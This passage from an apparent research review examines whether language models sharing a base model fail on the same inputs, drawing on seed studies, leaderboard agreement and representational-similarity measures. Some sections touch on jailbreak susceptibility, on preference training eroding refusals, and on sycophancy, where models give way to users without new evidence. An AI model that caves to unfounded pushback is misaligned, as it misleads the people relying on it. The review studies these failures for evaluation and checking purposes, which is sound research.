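The correlation may be low partly because the task is hard. All the judges that Hossain and colleagues trained in this way averaged 62 percent accuracy, while guessing would give 50 percent. Suppose two judges always answer the same 24 percent of items correctly and guess independently on the rest. Both would be 62 percent accurate, but phi would be only 0.19. The actual siblings had a higher phi, so they probably favored the wrong answer on some of the same items, in addition to guessing on the same items.

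### A hundred versions of BERT

Earlier work with BERT seems to contradict the twin study more directly. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained model 100 times on MNLI, a task where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of a new output layer.

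On ordinary MNLI questions, the siblings were very similar. All 100 scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent, and any two gave the same answer on 93.1 percent of questions on average. At 84 percent accuracy, this implies an average phi of at least

$$1 - \frac{0.069}{2 \times 0.16 \times 0.84} \approx 0.74$$

All 100 models got the same 526 of the 9,815 questions wrong. Some of these questions had doubtful labels, and others required counting or knowledge of the world, so the shared failures did not necessarily come from the base model.

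The models differed much more on HANS, a test designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence follows from another if it uses the same words. This fails when the words change roles. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. The 100 models' accuracy on such questions ranged from 0 to 66 percent.

On a broader group of questions where word overlap was misleading, accuracy ranged from 5 to 55 percent, so phi between the best and worst models could not exceed 0.21. Models with the same base and almost the same average score on ordinary questions therefore failed on very different inputs.

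McCoy and colleagues did not repeat the pretraining, so they could not measure an ancestry gap. They expected that repeating it would make the models vary even more.

### Does fine-tuning or pretraining matter more?

Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, varied both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed. They pretrained ten models at each of five BERT sizes and fine-tuned each model five times per task. On MNLI, siblings fine-tuned from the same pretrained model differed in whether they answered correctly on 7.2 to 8.6 percent of questions, depending on size. Models with different pretraining seeds differed on 10.1 to 10.7 percent. The fine-tuning seed therefore caused most of the disagreement, and changing the pretraining seed as well added only 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points.

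Zhong and colleagues split the average error rate $\mu$ into three parts:

$$\mu = B + P + F$$

For each question, $B$ is the square of the average error rate over all models, $P$ is the variance between pretraining runs, and $F$ is the average variance between fine-tunings of the same base model. $B$, $P$ and $F$ are then each averaged over the questions.

In the item-difficulty model, the ancestry gap comes from the variance between base models, so here it equals $P/[\mu(1-\mu)]$. The error correlation for models from separate runs is $(B-\mu^2)/[\mu(1-\mu)]$, and adding the gap gives the correlation for siblings. Zhong and colleagues do not report these correlations, but their results imply the following values.

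| BERT size | Average error rate | Siblings (phi) | Separate runs (phi) | Ancestry gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini | 26% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| Small | 23% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Medium | 21% | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Base | 19% | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| Large | 16% | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.05 |

The sibling value of 0.72 for the base size is close to the minimum of 0.74 implied by McCoy and colleagues' results. The ancestry gap appears at every size and in the same direction as in the twin study, but the two sets of results differ on how much fine-tuning can separate siblings.

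### Why do the results differ?

Putting the figures on comparable scales removes some of the disagreement.

| Study and measure | Same model asked again | Siblings | Separate runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues, corrected failure rates | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Chang and colleagues, estimated phi for single responses | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Zhong and colleagues, phi for BERT-base | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.65 |

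The ancestry gaps for single answers are similar, at about 0.08 in the twin study and 0.07 for BERT-base. But answers from siblings in the twin study were almost as similar as two responses from one model, while answers from BERT siblings were clearly less similar.

Sampling noise does not explain the disagreement between BERT siblings. A fine-tuned BERT classifier gives the label with the highest score, so it gives the same answer each time. Turning scores into labels can still lower the correlation, because a small change can reverse a close decision. If two models' scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, and half the scores fall on each side of the threshold, then

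$$\phi = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin(\rho)$$

A score correlation of 0.984 would give a phi of 0.89. The assumptions fit BERT only roughly, but 0.72 is low enough to suggest that close decisions don't explain all the disagreement between its siblings. The same calculation applies to the Qwen judges if they always chose the option with the higher probability. If they sampled their verdicts, sampling noise could account for much more of the difference from 0.984.

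Model size is unlikely to explain why the twin study and BERT results differ. The largest BERT model has about 340 million parameters, and siblings of a similar size in the twin study, at 300 million, had a corrected correlation of 0.981. Within BERT, fine-tuning seeds caused more variation in larger models, but the twin study found no similar decline in correlation among its larger siblings.

The difference between ordinary and unusual inputs is better supported. McCoy and colleagues tested the same 100 models on both MNLI and HANS, so neither the base model nor the fine-tuning can explain why the models agreed on MNLI but varied so much on HANS. McCoy and colleagues suggest that many different solutions fit the training data equally well. Word overlap and the real grammatical rule usually give the same answer on ordinary questions, so small changes in training could determine which one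 a sibling relies on. Siblings that rely on different ones would answer HANS questions differently.

Unusual inputs can also make the pretraining run matter more. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) describes BERT models that, like Zhong and colleagues' models, were trained with different pretraining and fine-tuning seeds. On a grammar test, siblings agreed on 91.5 percent of answers and models from separate pretraining runs on 89.7 percent. On the HANS questions where shortcuts fail, agreement was 88 percent for siblings and 82 percent for models from separate runs. These figures are not corrected for accuracy, but they suggest that differences from both stages of training show up on unfamiliar inputs.

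Chang and colleagues saw a similar pattern, with an ancestry gap of 0.173 for jailbreaks and 0.100 for plain harmful requests, averaged over all 25 recipes. However, siblings remained very similar on both, perhaps because their post-training covered both kinds of prompt. BERT siblings also differed considerably even on ordinary MNLI questions, which unusual inputs cannot explain.

New output layers could help explain that. Each BERT sibling had to learn from random starting weights how to turn the base model's features into three labels, while the twin study's siblings all inherited the same complete readout. This fits the earlier expectation that siblings with a common readout should stay closer together. But McCoy and colleagues changed the starting weights and the order of examples together, so we can't tell from their results how much each contributed.

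A shortage of examples seems a less likely explanation, since MNLI has several hundred thousand. But each MNLI example provides only one label, while an example response in the twin study provides a target for every word, so MNLI examples may constrain a model less. None of these studies varied the amount of data separately from the type of training.

For now, the high correlation in the twin study applies most clearly to siblings that keep the base model's readout and learn from the same examples. Siblings' mistakes are likely to differ more if a developer adds a new classifier to each one or uses them on inputs that their training barely covers.

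## Does different further training separate siblings' mistakes?

Few siblings in everyday use differ only in the order of their training examples. One company might fine-tune a base model to answer customers' questions, and another might fine-tune it to sort legal documents. If such siblings failed on the same inputs, one weakness in the base model could affect many products. Shared failures are hard to test for because models built for different jobs rarely answer the same questions.

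### One base model, different jobs

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) tested a general version of this worry in *Picking on the Same Person*. Their component-sharing hypothesis is that systems that share components, such as training data or a base model, more often fail the same people. For example, if many employers screened applicants with similar models, they could all reject the same person.

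For two models, their measure is the share of inputs on which both fail, divided by the share expected if they failed independently:

$$H = \frac{e_{AB}}{e_A e_B}, \qquad \phi = (H-1)\sqrt{\frac{e_A e_B}{(1-e_A)(1-e_B)}}$$

The second formula converts $H$ to phi. Two models that each miss 200 of 1,000 questions, 100 of them in common, have an $H$ of 2.5 and a phi of 0.375. If each missed 50 questions and $H$ stayed at 2.5, phi would be 0.08. It is therefore safest to compare $H$ between models with similar error rates.

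The first experiments varied the training data. Bommasani and colleagues used credit and census records to train small models from scratch to make different predictions about the same people. They trained the models either all on the same records or each on a separate sample of the same population. Models trained on the same records generally failed together more often, even though error rates were nearly identical in the two conditions. There were exceptions, and the difference shrank as the samples grew.

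The next experiments varied how much of a base model the systems shared. The base model, CLIP, was trained on a large collection of images paired with text. Using the same photographs of celebrities, one system had to detect earrings and the other necklaces. Bommasani and colleagues built each pair of systems in three ways: by fitting a linear classifier to CLIP's frozen activations (probing), by fine-tuning all of CLIP, and by training a network of the same design from scratch. They expected probing to produce the most joint failures and training from scratch the fewest.

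The networks trained from scratch had the most failures in common. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that these networks learned quirks of the celebrity photographs, their only training data, while CLIP's broader pretraining kept its descendants from doing so. If so, sharing a base model can make failures coincide less.

Among CLIP's descendants, probing produced more joint failures than fine-tuning, which matched the hypothesis. This could be because fine-tuning taught one or both networks to encode a feature that CLIP's frozen activations lack.

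For text, they adapted RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, to four classification tasks. Probing again produced the most similar outcomes. They also tried a method that changes only the constants added within each layer and leaves 99.92 percent of RoBERTa's parameters untouched. It produced outcomes about as similar as full fine-tuning did, so the share of unchanged weights is a poor guide to how similarly two descendants fail. But the four tasks used entirely different texts, so the experiment could not show whether siblings fail on the same inputs. It could only compare error rates between texts associated with men and with women.

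Li and colleagues set out to measure how errors in a base model spread to its descendants, but their main comparison has the same limitation. They fine-tuned eight image models separately on four datasets, including handwritten digits and satellite photographs, and correlated the descendants' average error rates between datasets. The correlation was high, partly because descendants of some base models, such as VGG16, made fewer errors on every dataset than descendants of others, such as ResNet50.

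This shows that a good base model tends to be good for several jobs. Comparing average scores does not show that the descendants make the same mistakes, and these descendants had no inputs in common. In another experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned eight language models on the same financial news and correlated their errors on individual inputs, but each model had a different base.

### Does the base model outweigh the instruction data?

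In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) compared how much the base model and the fine-tuning data influence 32 cognitive biases, systematic errors of judgement known from human psychology. To measure anchoring, for example, they asked a model to choose an allocation, either directly or after asking whether it intended to allocate more than 74 percent. The bias score is the normalised difference between the two answers and ranges from −1 to 1.

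The researchers fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, using three random seeds for each combination. Both datasets teach a model to respond to requests, but Flan covers more than 1,000 language tasks, mostly as single questions and answers, while Tulu-2 consists of conversations. Models trained on the same dataset should have similar biases if those biases come mainly from the instruction data, whereas siblings should have similar biases if they come mainly from pretraining.

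The siblings had more similar biases. When Itzhak and colleagues used an algorithm to sort the models into two groups by their biases, the groups matched the base models with two exceptions. Llama-2 and Mistral models that other developers had fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

The differences are smaller than this sorting suggests. The distance between models' lists of 32 bias scores was about 11 percent smaller when they shared a base model and about 4 percent smaller when they shared instruction data. In a more detailed comparison, with 200 scenarios for each of 30 biases, the figures were about 7 and 3 percent. The base model mattered more, but most of the distance between models remained when they shared it.

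Even similar fine-tuning left siblings noticeably different. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of each model on the original developers' instruction data, or a sample of it, and compared their average bias scores with those of the developers' fine-tuned model. Across the biases, the scores correlated at only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. The training method also differed, because Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Noise in the bias scores probably lowered these correlations too.

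The study does not provide an ancestry gap. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture, size and pretraining data, so they are much less alike than two base models from separate runs on the same data. A bias score is also an average, so it does not show whether siblings make the error in the same scenarios.

### Does common post-training remove differences between base models?

Two base models can also share most of their pretraining. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a one-billion-parameter model partway through pretraining, after about 49 billion tokens. They produced six different base models by pretraining each copy further on 500 million tokens, about 1 percent of the earlier total, from a different source. The sources included ordinary web text, mathematics, and safety text that contained harmful scenarios and critiques of unsafe answers.

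All six then received the same post-training. The first stage taught them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. After it, the six scored within about one percentage point of each other on refusals, instruction following and general ability. The second stage used pairs of better and worse responses to make the models more helpful, which also made them refuse harmful requests less often. Averaged over three tests, the refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points in the model whose pretraining ended with web text and by 24.0 points in the one that ended with safety text.

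The difference was largest on XSTest, where the losses were 51.9 and 35.7 points. If the two models had refused equally often before this stage, they must have responded differently to at least 16 percent of the prompts afterwards. Lu and colleagues found a similar difference when they replaced the second stage with reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task. Both models learned the task equally well, but one model's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points and the other's by 6.1.

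The order of the pretraining text also mattered. In another comparison, two models trained on the same safety text and filtered web text in opposite orders. The one trained on the safety text last lost 34.8 points on XSTest, and the one trained on it first lost 50.7. The effect was smaller when the final text was a much smaller share of pretraining. After about 4 trillion tokens, the same 500 million tokens made a difference of only about 0.5 points.

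So two base models can look equivalent after one stage of fine-tuning and then respond differently to the next. The same may be true of siblings that are fine-tuned differently and then given identical further training, although Lu and colleagues did not test this. They report how often the models refuse but do not compare which prompts each one fails on. The twin study found that siblings can differ in overall failure rate and still be weak on the same prompts, so a difference in average refusals does not show that the pattern of failures has changed.

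### What can leaderboards show about siblings?

Public leaderboards contain many descendants that different developers have fine-tuned in their own ways, and some leaderboards publish every answer. Kim and colleagues used answers from 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another. Same-wrong-answer agreement across all pairs of models averaged 0.42 on the first and 0.60 on the second. To find out which pairs agree more, they fitted a regression that accounts for the models' developers, sizes and accuracy.

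On the larger leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 7.6 percentage points more often if they shared a base architecture and 6.6 points more often if they came from the same developer. Kim and colleagues also report how often two models give the same wrong answer among all questions that at least one of them misses. A shared architecture raised that rate by 7.7 points from a baseline of 23.8%, an increase of about a third.

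Siblings normally have the same architecture, which is the arrangement of a network's layers and the operations they perform. However, models with the same architecture are not necessarily siblings, because two developers can pretrain it separately on different data and get base models with entirely different weights.

The increase of 0.076 is therefore an average over sibling and non-sibling pairs, and the regression cannot separate the two. If a quarter of these pairs were siblings and the others had no extra agreement, the increase for siblings would be about 0.30. If common design or similar training data caused all the extra agreement, the increase could be 0.076 for both kinds of pair.

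On the smaller leaderboard, accuracy had a larger effect on agreement than sharing a developer did. For two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the regression predicts about 0.14 more agreement than for two average models. Having the same developer adds only 0.02. Accurate models therefore tend to choose the same wrong answers even when they come from different companies. This may be partly because of the kinds of questions accurate models still miss, such as those with a wrong answer key.

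One pair on this leaderboard comes closer to a test of siblings. Llama 3.2 90B Vision and Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer on 97 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues consider this consistent with the vision model being built on the related language model. The result is evidence about fine-tuning only if Meta changed the language model's weights when it added vision. If Meta froze those weights and trained only new components, the two models would perform nearly the same computation on questions without images, so high agreement would be expected.

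Ancestry can also be hard to establish from public information. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, yet Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between them. A comparison group of supposedly unrelated models could contain undisclosed relatives, which would make the ancestry gap look smaller.

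### Does a model family have a common ancestor?

Studies of model families have a similar problem with labels. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) compared 17 models from eight families that answer questions about images. On VQAv2, a standard test, the average correlation between two models' per-question scores was 0.67 for models in the same family and 0.53 for models in different families. The difference was 0.13 to 0.15 on all three of the study's tests.

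Here, a family is a group of models with related names and designs. It contains several kinds of pair:

| Two models in the same family | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model | 3 |
| The same Molmo model with two different prompts | 1 |
| Models of different sizes | 9 |
| Different versions of similar size | 2 |

Only the three Qwen pairs are clearly siblings. Models of different sizes normally come from separate pretraining runs, so most of the 15 pairs do not have a common base model. The difference of about 0.13 therefore combines the effects of common weights, similar training data and similar design, and cannot be attributed to shared ancestry alone.

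The Qwen siblings offer some evidence about different fine-tuning. One had all its weights fine-tuned on VQAv2, and two others were fine-tuned on it with LoRA. On VQAv2, the fully fine-tuned model scored 84.8 percent and both LoRA models scored 83.6 percent. On TextVQA, which requires reading text in images, the fully fine-tuned model scored 67.2 percent and the better LoRA model 82.9 percent. If we treat these scores as shares of right answers, phi between those two models' errors on TextVQA cannot exceed about 0.65. Different fine-tuning can therefore make siblings' accuracy differ on one kind of question while leaving it nearly equal on another. The comparison does not show whether the fine-tuning method or some other difference in training caused the gap.

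Bugaud also calculates that the 17 models are equivalent to 2.86 independent ones on VQAv2. This figure comes from the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the correlation matrix:

$$n_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

If all pairs have the same correlation $r$, this equals $n/[1+(n-1)r^2]$. The formula for the effective number of models has $r$ in place of $r^2$, so it gives a lower number, about 1.7 with the VQAv2 correlations. The 2.86 figure measures how many directions the models' scores vary in, while 1.7 measures how much averaging their errors would reduce the noise.

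Family membership explains little of this loss. If every pair had the cross-family correlation of 0.53, the 17 models would still count as only about 1.8 independent ones. Removing close relatives would do little to make this group more independent, although relatives can matter on particular questions. On 2.5 percent of VQAv2 questions, the best model was right but an accuracy-weighted vote gave the wrong answer. Having each family vote first and then combining the families' answers raised accuracy on those questions by 26 percentage points. It lowered accuracy on easier questions, however, and overall accuracy fell from 86.70 to 86.57 percent.

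### Do differently trained siblings give way on the same questions?

The closest test of siblings with different post-training concerns sycophancy, the tendency to give way to a user who offers no new evidence. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) used 240 short accounts of moral situations. In one, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers wrote the model's first verdict, so every model started from the same answer. The user then disagreed, and the model gave a second verdict.

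For each account, they measured how much more likely the model was to change its verdict after the user disagreed than after a neutral remark. They listed the accounts where this difference was largest for each model, then tested how well one model's list predicts another's.

Two lists could match simply because both models change their verdicts on the same accounts even without pressure. Huang and Cai therefore first predicted the released model's list from the other model's responses without pressure. They then added the other model's own list and measured how much the prediction improved:

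$$I = 1 - \frac{\text{squared error with the list}}{\text{squared error without the list}}$$

A value of 1 means that the list removes all the remaining error, and 0 means that it adds nothing. For six released models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the results were:

| Model used to predict the released model's list | $I$ when the user states an opposing opinion |
|---|---|
| The same model just after preference training | 0.85 to 0.98 |
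| The best sibling with different post-training | at most 0.44 |
| The base model | at most 0.15 |

For Tülu-3 8B, using the released model's own earlier version removed 85 percent of the remaining error, compared with 19 percent for a sibling. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the researchers also tried to identify the accounts on which the released model gives way most. About 90 percent of the picks made with the model's own earlier version were correct, compared with about 50 percent of those made with a sibling.

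These siblings are clearly less alike than those in the twin study. A correlation of 0.984 would correspond to about 0.97 on a scale of explained variation, although the two studies measure different behaviour and Huang and Cai first remove what the responses without pressure can predict. That step makes their test strict, since two siblings with a low $I$ could still change many of the same verdicts because some accounts are difficult for both even without pressure.

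A changed verdict also isn't always a mistake. Huang and Cai ran every account with both possible first verdicts, so giving way sometimes corrected a wrong one. The model's own earlier version is a very demanding standard for a sibling because it is the model's direct ancestor. A fairer comparison would be a sibling that had received the same post-training separately. Without models from a second pretraining run, the results can't show whether siblings with different post-training are still more alike than unrelated models.

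Even so, this is good evidence that different post-training can change which inputs a model is weak on, as well as how often it fails. This pattern of weaknesses formed mostly during the supervised and preference stages, and little of it was predictable from the base model.

The type of training seems to matter. Huang and Cai also examined five models trained directly from the OLMo-3 7B base model with reinforcement learning alone. On a measure that combined several kinds of user reply, the base model's list removed 33 to 94 percent of the remaining error for these five. This fits Shi and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning left most of a base model's features in place and added few new ones. Two siblings that both stayed this close to their base model would probably give way on many of the same questions, so a developer looking for a checker within the family has more reason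 to try one with different supervised and preference training.

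## Does measured feature overlap predict which models fail together?

If shared features lead to shared mistakes, pairs of models with more similar activations should have more correlated errors. Researchers have to test this among pairs with the same kind of relationship. In the jailbreak study by Chang and colleagues, siblings' failure rates were much more correlated than those of models from separate pretraining runs on the same data. A similarity measure that could only detect a common base model would therefore seem to predict correlated failures across the whole collection, but no better than a list of which models have the same base, and neither would help a developer choose between two siblings.

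### How the ReSi benchmark works

In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by comparing models that differ only in their training seeds. They tested 24 measures of representational similarity, using 14 architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite one another).

Two of the benchmark's six tests compare activations with answers. For each combination of architecture and dataset, the basic design is to train ten models, which form 45 pairs. The researchers scored how similar each pair's activations were in the last hidden layer, then checked whether the more similar pairs also behaved more alike. One test uses the difference in accuracy between the two models. The other uses their individual predictions, mainly through the share of inputs on which they choose different labels:

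$$\Delta_{acc} = |a_A - a_B|, \qquad \Delta_{dis} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}_A(x) \neq \hat{y}_B(x)\right]$$

A second version of the prediction test compares the probabilities that the models give to each label. Each test gives a Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two rankings of the pairs agree, one by internal similarity and one by behaviour. It is 1 if the rankings match exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

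Some of the language models in the benchmark are siblings that share a pretrained model. Klabunde and colleagues fine-tuned a single pretrained ALBERT model, a compact variant of BERT, several times with different seeds, and did the same with SmolLM2, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. Their BERT models instead started from the base models described in *The MultiBERTs*, which come from separate pretraining runs.

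The best measure overall for language was centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is also one of the most widely used. Let $r_i$ be a model's activation vector for input $i$, after subtracting the average over all inputs, and let $S_{ij} = r_i \cdot r_j$. The matrix $S$ then records which inputs have similar activations. For two models with matrices $S$ and $S'$,

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} S_{ij}\, S'_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} S_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} S_{ij}'^{\,2}}}$$

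CKA is 1 if two models arrange the inputs in the same way, apart from rotation and overall scale. Two models can therefore have a CKA of 1 even if they use different directions for the same features.

### How well do the scores predict disagreement?

The table gives the correlation between internal similarity and agreement on individual labels for four of the measures. MNLI is the three-label task from the earlier BERT experiments, and SST2 asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative.

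| Measure | BERT, separate runs (MNLI / SST2) | ALBERT siblings (MNLI / SST2) | SmolLM2 siblings (MNLI / SST2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | −0.01 / 0.51 | 0.57 / 0.58 | 0.12 / 0.50 |
| Ranking of similarities between inputs | 0.19 / 0.59 | 0.47 / 0.58 | 0.00 / 0.15 |
| Overlap of each input's ten nearest neighbours | 0.17 / 0.23 | −0.05 / 0.12 | −0.03 / 0.06 |
| Overlap of the spaces the activations span | 0.01 / −0.07 | −0.16 / −0.05 | −0.23 / 0.06 |

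CKA has some predictive value for siblings, with an average correlation of 0.44 across the four cases. Even the highest correlation, 0.58, accounts for only about a third of the variation in how the pairs rank. The two measures in the bottom rows are close to useless for siblings, so whether feature overlap predicts shared failures depends heavily on which measure of similarity a researcher uses.

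The best measure also depends on the kind of data. Averaged over all six tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Across ten combinations of graph model and dataset, CKA's correlation with agreement on labels ranged from −0.21 to 0.53.

Klabunde and colleagues also give detailed results for one model and dataset of each kind. Among the 24 measures, the highest correlation with the difference in accuracy was 0.42 for graphs, 0.35 for language and 0.36 for images. For the difference in predicted probabilities, the highest values were 0.63, 0.56 and 0.45. Each of these six figures came from a different measure. They are higher than a researcher could expect from a measure chosen in advance, without knowing which would turn out best.

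All these figures are uncertain because they come from small numbers of models. Ten models form 45 pairs, but the pairs are not independent, since each model appears in nine of them. The usual threshold for significance at the 5 percent level, a correlation of about 0.29 for 45 independent pairs, therefore does not apply. Suppose one model trained badly, so that its nine pairs had the lowest similarity and the most disagreement. The correlation would be about 0.48 even if the measure were useless for the other 36 pairs.

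Something like this may have happened on SST2, where CKA also correlated with the difference in accuracy, at 0.66 for ALBERT and 0.48 for SmolLM2. On MNLI, the ALBERT siblings' CKA correlated at only 0.17 with the difference in accuracy but at 0.57 with agreement on labels. The MNLI result is better evidence that internal similarity can predict which siblings give the same answers, though it comes from one base model and one task.

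Unlike error correlation, label agreement also doesn't adjust for accuracy. If two models disagree on 4 percent of SST2 questions, their error correlation (phi) is 0.58 when each misses 5 percent and 0.78 when each misses 10 percent, but the benchmark would treat their behavior as equally similar in both cases.

### Can the measures tell which features a model uses?

Models that rely on different features tend to fail on different inputs, as in the earlier example where one model followed a shortcut and another followed the real cue. A useful similarity measure should at least distinguish such models. Another of ReSi's tests checks this by adding artificial shortcuts to the training data.

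Klabunde and colleagues trained models on data with a shortcut that could give away the label. For BERT it was a special token at the start of each sentence, and for image models it was a coloured dot. They varied how often the shortcut matched the right label and trained five models at each level. They then measured the models' activations on inputs with random shortcuts, where relying on the shortcut no longer helps. A similarity measure passes if models trained with equally reliable shortcuts score as more similar to each other than to the rest.

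A perfect separation scores 1 on this test, and random guessing with three groups of five models would score about 0.29. CKA scored 1.00 for ResNet18, an image network, but only 0.38 for BERT on SST2, where the best measures, all based on nearest neighbours, scored 0.64. The BERT models also came from different pretraining runs, which may have hidden the effect of the shortcut. Still, high or low CKA between two BERT models would have been weak evidence about whether they relied on the same feature.

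### Why one score can miss the difference that matters

A model's answer may depend on a small part of its activations. Suppose two models each have two directions in their last layer. One encodes the topic of the text, has a standard deviation of 10 and is the same in both models. The other determines whether the model answers "yes" or "no", has a standard deviation of 1 and is unrelated between the models. The two models will then agree on only half the questions.

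If each direction $k$ has variance $\lambda_k$ in both models, and its values in the two models have correlation $\rho_k$, then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_k \lambda_k^2\, \rho_k^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}$$

In this example, CKA is 10,000/10,001, or 0.9999. The topic direction has 100 times the variance of the direction that decides the answer. CKA weights directions by the square of their variance, so the direction that decides the answer has almost no effect on the score.

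Giving every direction equal weight only helps in simple cases. Some measures do roughly this by averaging the correlations $\rho_k$, which would give 0.5 here and reveal the difference. But if the models shared another 98 minor directions, the average would rise to 0.99, even though their answers would still match only half the time. This may also help explain why the robust image models discussed earlier could look more alike on images where their predictions differed.

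To give the right directions more weight, a researcher would need to know which ones each model's readout uses. At the last layer, keeping only those directions amounts to comparing the models' answers. A list of shared features doesn't include which directions each readout uses, so we shouldn't expect any score based on features alone to predict shared mistakes reliably.

Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, tried to improve on CKA and a related measure, distance correlation. They turn a layer's similarity matrix into the probabilities of a random walk that steps more often between similar inputs:

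$$P = \frac{1}{N}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top} + \alpha\, C$$

Here $C$ is the centred similarity matrix, $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, and $\alpha$ is small enough to keep every probability at or above zero. One version of the method compares $P^t$, which describes $t$ steps of the walk, between models. The other multiplies the matrices of several layers, so two inputs count as close if some third input is near the first in one layer and near the second in another.

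Khandait and Gerken report the best results so far on ReSi's accuracy and prediction tests for both language and images. Combining layers helps because siblings can match at one layer and diverge at the next. Taking more steps does not solve the problem of small directions, because with the version of CKA above, the weight of each direction changes from $\lambda_k^2$ to $\lambda_k^{2t}$. With two steps, the direction that decides the answer in the example would count for one part in 100 million instead of one in 10,000.

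### A more specific property of the base model

A single property of the representation may predict behaviour better than overall similarity does, if researchers know which property the task needs. Yang and Park studied this in an artificial world where they knew that property in advance (*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, 2026).

Yang and Park pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The cities appeared only as code names, so each model had to work out their arrangement from the statements. The models differed only in their starting weights and the order of the data. They then fine-tuned each model to give the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The generalisation test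 mixed cities from both groups.

The models' final pretraining losses all fell within a 5 percent band, but their accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7 to 50 percent. Accuracy on new questions of the familiar kind predicted generalisation poorly, because the median model scored 89 percent on them and many models did well without generalising. When Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the base models 14 times each, the fine-tuning seed usually mattered much less than the pretraining seed, but results for base models of intermediate quality varied considerably between fine-tuning runs.

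This exception may be relevant to the hundred BERT siblings that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned, whose accuracy on some HANS questions varied widely. BERT could be an intermediate case for those questions, with a representation that supports the grammatical rule and the word-overlap shortcut about equally well, but neither study tested this.

Accuracy on the mixed questions depended on whether a base model represented both groups of cities on one accurate map. In a separate version of the experiment, Yang and Park added each city's true coordinates to the model's activations throughout pretraining and fine-tuning, and accuracy rose from 17 to 90 percent. When they shuffled the coordinates, so that each city had a consistent signal for the wrong location, accuracy stayed at 17 percent.

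They also transferred a representation from one model to another. They continued pretraining a poor model while pulling its layer-5 activations $h_5$ towards those of a good one, by adding the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h_5(x;\theta) - h_5(x;\theta_{teacher}) \rVert^2$$

and kept this loss during fine-tuning. Two poor models treated in this way reached 28 and 27 percent on the mixed questions. Training a poor model to match the good one's next-word predictions instead raised their agreement on the most likely next word from 81 percent to 83 or 84 percent, but accuracy on the mixed questions was only 7 percent.

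Yang and Park changed the activations and saw the behaviour change, which is much stronger evidence than a correlation. When they used 274 different models as teachers for the same poor model, its accuracy on the mixed questions also correlated at 0.70 with how well the teacher had generalised. Making two models more alike internally can therefore make them more alike in how well they generalise.

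Yang and Park also found the effect outside the artificial world when they repeated the transfer with Pythia, a family of language models that includes several pretraining runs of the same size. They tested the models on questions that combine two facts, of a kind not covered in fine-tuning. In the version with 160 million parameters, copying a strong run's representation into a weak one raised accuracy to 40.3 percent, compared with 25.6 percent in a control where the weak model received its own representation. Only representations from deep layers had this effect, which is another reason to be careful about scores from a single layer.

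Overall accuracy is an average, so it does not show which questions a model misses. A good map should help both models answer correctly, but two poor maps could be wrong about different cities. The results support the idea that siblings inherit much of their ability to generalise, but don't establish that they fail on the same inputs.

Fine-tuning can also change the inherited representation. Across the 278 models, those whose weights changed most during fine-tuning tended to generalise worst. Yang and Park suggest that a model with an unsuitable representation fits the new task by reshaping that representation. When they limited how quickly the representation could change, the models' accuracy on familiar questions came to range from 10 to 86 percent, and those with poor representations could no longer learn the task well. Siblings fine-tuned on a task that suits their base model may therefore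 keep more of their shared representation than siblings fine-tuned on a task that suits it badly.

### Can writing style predict shared failures?

Developers often can't see a model's activations, so a measure based on outputs would be more practical. Tieman and Markou tested whether the similarity between two models' writing predicts how often they choose the same wrong answer on unrelated tests. They collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts and used a file compressor to compare the responses.

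A compressor shortens text by exploiting patterns in it. If two responses have patterns in common, compressing them together takes less space than compressing them separately. Let $C(x)$ be the compressed length of response $x$, and $C(xy)$ the compressed length of both responses joined together. The distance between them is

$$\text{NCD}(x,y) = \frac{C(xy) - \min\{C(x), C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x), C(y)\}}$$

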